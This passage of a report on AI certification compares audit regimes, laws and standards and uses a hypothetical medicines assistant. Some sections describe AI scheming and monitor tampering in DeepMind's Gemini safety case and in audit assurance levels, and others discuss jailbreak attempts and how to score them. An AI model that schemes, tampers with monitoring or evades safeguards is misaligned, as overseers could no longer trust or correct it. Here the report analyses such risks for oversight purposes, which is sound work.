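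With that knowledge, METR could compare Anthropic's public report with what was happening inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer with only the public report could have checked every step of its reasoning and still missed the understatement. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

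The interviews gave METR evidence that benchmark scores could not have provided. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might soon change. Such statements are still attestations, though an interviewer can at least ask the researchers what they saw.

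Readers of METR's findings can see less of the evidence than METR could. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News reports disagreement within METR's team. Another expert might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, which outsiders cannot check.

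Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap", which would worsen the risk that worries METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details of method, but it also makes evidence of rapid progress harder to publish as that progress becomes more important. One remedy would be to let a second examiner, bound by the same secrecy, read the redacted evidence and report whether she agrees.

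| METR's exercise | What METR could examine | What it had to take largely on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | The internal models, through its own tests | The companies' accounts of how they used and monitored AI |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The reasoning in the internal report | The facts in that report |
| Study of automated research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data; the private and public reports; staff, in interviews | That Anthropic had supplied the relevant data in full |

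The last entry matters because a company can accidentally omit a lot, as OpenAI did with its first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

A certifier that examines documents but not the product can miss a manufacturer's use of unapproved materials, as happened with breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. TÜV reviewed the design file and audited PIP's quality system on visits announced in advance, but did not test the implants. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By then, surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

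The documents described a product that PIP was not making, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. Opening a few implants or comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold might have exposed the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV, arguing that it should have done more. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the rules then in force, a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for compensation mostly to national law.

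National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in a 2020 PIP case it accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 the Court of Appeal in Paris found TÜV negligent. A patient who saw the certificate could hardly have known that TÜV had no general duty to look inside an implant.

An AI certifier who reads a company's safety report without running the model is in much the same position as TÜV. The European court's rule would help her only once she had grounds for suspicion, and a developer's report rarely includes facts that would provide them. She could therefore insist on examining the model directly, if only on a small scale, whether or not she suspects a problem. For the medicines assistant, she might put 100 questions of her own, without notice, to the version that patients use.

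### Changing how auditors are chosen and paid

METR depends on companies for access, but most auditors also depend on them for fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured what happens when companies no longer pay their own auditors. Under Gujarat's rules, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

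The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

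Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

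By these figures, a clean audit was weak evidence of compliance before the reform. If every plant reported for excess particles did exceed the limit, auditors passed 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%. A clean report was then only 1.1 times as likely for a compliant plant as for an offender. If the 80% reduction applied equally to particles, auditors under the new system would have passed about 18% of offenders, and the ratio would have been nearly 6. The instruments and the pollutants had not changed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so selecting more honest auditors cannot explain the difference.

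The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A regulator who adopted only the central pool, for example, should not expect the full effect.

Some of the changes would also be harder to copy in AI certification. Random assignment requires a pool of competent examiners, and few organisations can yet assess the most capable models. Repeating a measurement works well for particles in a chimney, where everyone agrees on the method, but two honest teams may reach different results when they test the same AI system. For the medicines assistant, a health authority could still choose the examiner, collect her fee from the maker and have a second team regrade a random tenth of her transcripts.

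### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

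Anthropic began doing this on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

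METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic has removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

These terms apply only to METR so far. UA.News describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. A reader told only that an "independent evaluator" examined a model should therefore ask which tier it belonged to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as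 an evaluator and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI has moved more slowly in public. When Anthropic's arrangement began, UA.News still described OpenAI's version as a promise. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring gave two outsiders a close look at one set of systems, but it was a one-off project rather than continuing access.

It is too early to judge the new arrangement by its results. McCandlish says METR's study of automated research began well before the arrangement and is separate from it, so the study's heavy redactions do not show how the new terms will work. They do suggest that the first dispute may be over commercially sensitive information, some of which Anthropic says it cannot publish, such as details of computing power and training. Much of the evidence about the speed of AI research could fall under that description, depending on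 how broadly the company interprets the permitted categories.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the details appeared, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to serve as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers worth a great deal of money. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

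Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than access. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could pay for a good deal of computing if it had to. But it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the maker does not want to show it, so its work depends on the companies in that respect.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that a team of six cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. But the team doesn't have to read everything. Checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the error that exposed Claude's reasoning to scoring in 8% of training episodes, and one person could do that in a few days. The team is much less likely to find an error that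 affects 1 sample in 10,000, or a danger in a project that nobody mentions to them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank cannot remove inspectors for findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic, as Gyges points out, can end METR's access when it likes. METR may publish a report without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic could still end the access METR needs for the next one.

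A company could reduce this problem without waiting for a law or giving up its freedom to dismiss evaluators. It could agree to a fixed term, promise to announce any early end to their access, and let them publish their account of the reasons.

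## What certification regimes require today

Most certificates and audits for AI cover how a company manages its systems, and few require the certifier to test one. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems and, separately, general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Six US companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Buyers more often encounter private schemes: the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the accountants' report SOC 2, and AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

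| Regime | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Evidence accepted | What a buyer may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk system and its maker's quality management | The maker | The maker's documents and tests | That an outsider checked the system |
| EU AI Act, outside review | The same | A "notified body", which an EU government has authorised | Documents and the maker's tests; the body's own tests if those fall short | That the body always runs the system |
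| EU code for general-purpose AI | Models that pose systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Tests by both | That outsiders tested every new model |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework and risk assessments | The developer | The developer's published statements | That the state verified them |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance | An auditor whom the developer hires | Whatever materials the auditor needs | That a compliant developer's model is safe |
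| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors whom the state designates or registers | The auditor's choice; she must disclose gaps | That California endorses the auditor or the system |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Left to the companies and their auditors | That the companies passed a common test |
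| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management of AI work | A certification body | Documents, interviews and sampled records | That the company's AI products are safe |
| SOC 2 | Controls over systems and data | An accounting firm | Documents, interviews and, for type 2, sampled records | That the AI's answers are accurate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its maker's controls | An accredited auditor and independent testers | Documents and recurring technical tests | That the agent resists attacks nobody tried |

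### The EU's self-assessed and outside-assessed systems

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. For most of them, including screening job applicants and scoring borrowers, the maker attests to its own system's compliance. It checks its documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Products examined by an outside assessor, called a notified body, carry the same mark followed by that body's identification number, so buyers can tell the two apart.

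Makers of biometric systems need a notified body unless they have fully applied recognised standards. Products that already needed outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, keep their existing procedure, and the Act adds its own requirements. Whether the medicines assistant needs outside review could depend on how its maker describes its purpose. EU rules generally require a notified body for software intended to inform treatment decisions. If the maker describes the assistant as a source of general information, it may need no outside review, even though patients ask it the same questions about doses.

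Annex VII of the Act sets out when a notified body may go beyond the maker's documents. The body can ask the maker for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It may also run extra tests during its periodic audits. A body that finds the maker's test report convincing can therefore approve a system without running it, much as TÜV certified PIP's breast implants without testing them.

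None of these procedures is compulsory yet for high-risk systems. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A seller who advertises an outside review under the Act in December 2026 may have had one before it was required, but should be able to name the notified body and show its certificate.

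General-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it does not require an outside evaluator. Companies may sign the code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that do must have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or unless an early search finds nobody qualified. The first exception leaves a good deal to the developer's judgement, because an outside evaluation would help to establish whether the new model is similarly safe.

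The evaluators do not issue a certificate. Their results go into the developer's report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so.

Seth and Sankarapu think outsiders could check part of what Article 55 requires if developers gave them controlled access. Of the regimes they examine in detail, they rate Singapore's AI Verify best. It links broad principles to specific tests and questionnaires, though these do not establish whether a system has hidden objectives.

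### California and New York rely on the developer's word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols publicly (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could meet this last requirement by saying so.

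The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a published statement better evidence than ordinary publicity, because the company risks a penalty if the statement is false. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it does little about honest mistakes like the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has to look for such mistakes.

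An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside checks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying them. They place SB 53 in their worst category, for claims that need deeper access than independent verifiers usually have. They also list civil penalties among the provisions that legislators dropped, which overstates how much they removed, since SB 53 has its own penalties.

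New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles the California and Illinois laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as almost identical, except that Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes a common model emerging among the states. A buyer who hears that a developer "complies with the RAISE Act" can therefore conclude that it published certain documents and accepted certain reporting duties, but not that any New York official read its risk assessment and agreed with it.

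### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but the audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

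The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended. The auditor has stronger rights than an outside reader of an SB 53 report. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, have access to all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The right of access does not in itself require the auditor to test a model. The necessary materials could be meeting notes, approval records and test reports.

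Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor checks. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins say it is the developer's compliance with its legal duties, while Carahsoft says it is compliance with the developer's own safety framework. These audits differ little, because the main legal duties are to publish such a framework and follow it. In both cases, the developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies.

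Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that a safety team will review every new model before release. The auditor can ask for the reviews, compare their dates with the release dates and interview the team. The developer has kept its promise if the team reviewed every model, even if the reviewers missed a serious danger each time, and has broken it if the team skipped even one harmless model. A developer that promises little also has fewer ways to fail the audit.

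Illinois has stronger rules on publishing audits than on choosing auditors. According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer therefore cannot hide a bad result, though redactions may hide the reasons for it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the same arrangement in Gujarat, auditors passed most of the plants that exceeded the pollution limit.

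Illinois also requires developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A buyer interested in a particular model may learn more from that disclosure than from the compliance audit, especially if it names the evaluators and describes their methods.

### California regulates the auditors

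On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors instead of adding an audit duty to SB 53. SB 813 creates a designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither system exists yet. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designation and until 1 January 2029 to open the register, after which only registered auditors may sell covered audits.

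SB 813 does not require any company to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI system, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covered audits of an AI system or model itself. The enacted text is more modest than the description in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, where the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents it as a framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks.

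The enacted law also gives certification less legal effect than the original bill would have. Under the original bill (see the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model that caused an injury. A patient harmed by a certified medicines assistant would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant in court but does not decide the case. Developers therefore lost a strong reason to seek certificates and to look for the most lenient certifier.

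AB 1405 regulates what a registered auditor must give her client. By the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), her report must include:

- the scope, the results and the documents that support them;
- possible remedies for each deficiency;
- whether the company followed its own safety protocols, where these are within scope;
- anything within scope that she did not assess, and any material gaps in her evidence or access.

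Many AI evaluations have left out the last item, although it was what their readers most needed to know. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company she audited, but not to the public. A buyer should ask for the whole report, because sales material is unlikely to include the limitations. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own professional standards, provided their report covers the same subjects.

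The independence rules cover obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own work, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek a job at the company during the audit, and an earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Both laws allow the audited company to pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still have an incentive to please the client in order to be hired again.

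Each law also requires the state to disclaim any endorsement, which shows that legislators foresaw that companies might advertise a designation or registration number. Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them, and that Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

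### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no regulatory requirement. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

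Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". As in Illinois, the company decides what is intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method, so one signatory could comply by hiring a laboratory to attack its monitoring, and another by hiring accountants to review its procedures.

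The companies met officials on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that second date. The companies have not explained whether the auditors will monitor the safety of models or check whether controls operate as intended, which is a much smaller job. They may also be hiring auditors a month before the standards those auditors would use are in place.

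### What private certificates cover

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown a certification body that it runs a system for managing its AI work. The standard, published in 2023, covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. The certification body first reads the documents and checks that the company is ready, then examines whether staff follow the procedures by interviewing them, watching them work and sampling records. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for such bodies, the certification body returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

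For the medicines assistant, the certifier might pick 20 risk assessments and confirm that a responsible manager approved each one, but this sample would not include any of the assistant's conversations. To avoid confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from using the certification mark on a product or in any way that implies the product passed. A company therefore cannot correctly say "our ISO 42001-certified assistant", but it may be able to say "our company holds an ISO 42001 certificate". Buyers should also check the certificate's scope, which might include the research office in Dublin but not the team that runs the assistant.

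A management certificate can reasonably stay valid longer than a finding about one model, since a company may follow the same procedures through many releases. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

SOC 2 reports are common among companies that store other people's data. An accounting firm writes the report under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is the only required subject, and companies can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The report contains the accountant's opinion on controls that the company itself has described. It is not a certificate, though many companies call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

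Suppose the maker has a rule that two pharmacists must approve every change to the assistant's database of medicine leaflets. A type 1 report covers whether the rule was in place on one date, say 1 March, and whether it was suitably designed, meaning that it would achieve its purpose if people followed it. A type 2 report also covers whether the rule worked throughout a period, say from March to August, so the accountant has to look at actual changes and find the two approvals for each.

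A type 1 report could be accurate even if the company's pharmacists stopped checking anything on 2 March. A type 2 report is stronger, but it usually relies on samples. If the accountant draws 25 of several thousand changes at random and finds both approvals every time, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 11% at 95% confidence, so hundreds of changes could have gone through without proper approval. The accountant may also find exceptions and still give a favourable overall opinion, so buyers need to read the test results as well as the opinion. Neither type of report would normally reveal that both pharmacists had approved the wrong dose.

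AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. An accredited auditor reviews the maker's controls, and independent testers test the agent itself by trying to make it produce harmful or false output, misuse its tools or obey an attacker. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the maker has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

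Recurring tests address a weakness of annual audits, but a maker that updates its agent every week would still release about 13 versions between quarterly tests. A buyer may also think a pass means that the agent resists attacks in general, when it means only that the agent stayed within the scheme's allowed failure rate on the attacks the testers tried. Where certification is tied to insurance, an insurer that approves a faulty agent may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to test properly, but it also gains customers by making certification attainable.

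### How financial auditors rank evidence

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has explicit rules on the reliability of evidence. Under its standard AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

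An auditor checking whether a company owns 10,000 crates of medicine can ask the warehouse manager, read the stock list or count a sample of crates. The manager's answer may help her plan the count but cannot replace it. To check a bank balance, she writes to the bank and has it reply directly to her, so that the company cannot alter the letter.

An equivalent ranking for the medicines assistant would put the certifier's own questions to the live system first, logs supplied by the maker second, and a manager's assurance that patients rarely complain third. If another company hosts the assistant, the certifier could also ask that company to send her the traffic records directly. The descriptions of the Illinois law and the White House accord published so far contain no such ranking, so an auditor could rely largely on interviews unless her professional standards forbid it. A firm of licensed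 accountants would bring its own standards, but a new AI auditor might have none.

AS 1105 requires evidence to be relevant as well as reliable. The answers to the certifier's own 100 questions are highly reliable evidence of how the assistant responded, but they are hardly relevant to whether a drug company's leaflets went into its training data. The developer's assurance is relevant to that but less reliable. A financial auditor in that position would look for corroboration, such as purchase records for the data.

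The rules also need someone to enforce them. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian accounts, probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had failed for three years to request account information directly from a bank in Singapore and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly was already a well-known audit procedure for such balances. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

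### How Common Criteria sets the strength of an attack

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. At every assurance level, the laboratory must run its own attacks on the product and cannot rely on the maker's test results alone.

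The scheme has five levels of vulnerability analysis, each tied to an assumed attacker, and evaluators get more access to the product at higher levels. At the first level, they search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. At the second, they also analyse the maker's design documents for new weaknesses. From the third level up, they receive the source code or its equivalent, and they search more methodically as the assumed attacker becomes stronger.

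Evaluators use the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* to score an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it and equipment that the attack requires. An attack that scores up to 9 points is within "basic" potential, 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate" and 20 to 24 is "high". Three possible attacks on the medicines assistant would score as follows, assuming free use of the chat window and an ordinary computer.

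| | Untrained person, one day | Expert, seven hours | Experts in several fields, two months, with restricted design documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opportunity and equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Attack potential | Basic | Basic | Moderate |

The maker's claim that no untrained person will obtain an overdose in a day is at the bottom of this scale. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one of the better-protected models. If they used only public knowledge, a product with that weakness would fail even the lowest level of Common Criteria. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a filter that stops all but a few experts can still prevent a lot of harm, and the scheme's designers chose the points for conventional products, where a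 repair usually closes a weakness for good. Still, the method would make AI certificates easier to compare, because a second laboratory can test a claim such as "resists attacks of up to 9 points".

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a specific version of a product in a specific configuration. If the maker changes the product, it has to show that the change does not affect security or have the laboratory evaluate it again. This requirement already causes trouble for software that needs frequent patches, and it would cause more for an AI model that its maker adjusts every week.

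Makers can also narrow the claim being certified. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 at evaluation assurance level 4 out of 7. The laboratory had evaluated it against requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Those assumptions suited some office networks, but not a computer connected to the open internet. A buyer who looked only at the level could have bought the system for use in conditions that the certificate excluded.

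## What evidence each kind of claim should require

Common Criteria grades a product's certificate partly by the attacker the evaluation assumes. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of AI companies by how much error and dishonesty the auditor could detect. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident the auditor can be in her conclusion, so an audit at the highest level could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

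| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor adds | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Her own tests of one system through a programming interface, with filters on and off; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Repeats of the company's own tests; extensive adversarial testing; some access to internal activity; a check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas she did not sample; sustained concealment |
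| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that expose tampering; checks on the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

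At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's word. At level 2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered, but still assumes nobody is actively deceiving her. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company has to pay her. Level 4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat, for example if the United States and China agreed on common safety standards and wanted to verify compliance.

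Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI developers and want the companies with the most advanced models to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. Fortune (2026) likens level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already arrange, so making level 1 the minimum would mostly extend existing practice to companies that lag behind.

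The level of an audit does not determine which claims the auditor can support. An auditor who spends three weeks questioning a model through a programming interface cannot establish that patients receive at most 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, because patients ask different questions. A certifier with a large random sample of patient conversation logs could establish this without seeing the model's weights. A certificate should therefore state the evidence for each claim as well as the level of the audit.

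### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument, the first of which is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found growing interest among governments and developers but little clarity about what such a case would look like.

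For the medicines assistant, the top claim might be that at most 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous answer. The maker would then argue that a large enough sample of logs contained none, that the sample represents what patients ask, that the grader misses few dangerous answers, and that patients still use the version that produced the logs. Each step needs its own evidence. Listing the steps makes gaps harder to overlook, such as a sample that excludes every conversation with a photograph.

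In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the argument.

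The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to put the premise in doubt. To cause severe harm, an AI model might need only to get a single bad change past ordinary checks.

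Barrett's team judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not defined severe harm, described in detail how its staff would use the model, or explained how long its argument would remain valid. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release the model or had meant it as research, so they may have held it to a stricter standard than its purpose required.

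Safety cases can also become "paper safety", engineers' term for documents that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Feakins and colleagues, worries that writing safety cases harms researchers' judgement and would rather they focused on collecting evidence. Barrett's team tried to counter this bias by setting out to show that the system was unsafe.

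Feakins and colleagues say developers should start the safety case at the design stage. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it passed its final tests. The comparison works less well for language models because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The maker of the medicines assistant can still choose its training data carefully and restrict what the assistant may answer, but it cannot derive the failure rate from those choices and has to measure it.

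### Liability, or no certificates yet

A cheaper alternative is to let makers declare their own systems safe and hold them liable if they are wrong. The maker knows the system best, can act without waiting for an examiner, and cannot shift the blame to a certifier. Small companies would also avoid a certification fee that might exceed their revenue. This works reasonably well when victims can recognise the harm and trace it to its cause, and the maker can afford to compensate them.

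Patients harmed by an AI medicines assistant may be unable to prove their case. Suppose dangerous answers cause $50 million of harm a year and a $10 million repair would prevent all of it. If patients can prove their case for only 5% of the harm, the maker expects to pay $2.5 million, so it saves money by leaving the fault in place. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages, and legislators could penalise a false declaration even if nobody was hurt. Neither remedy would help much after a catastrophe that bankrupted the maker.

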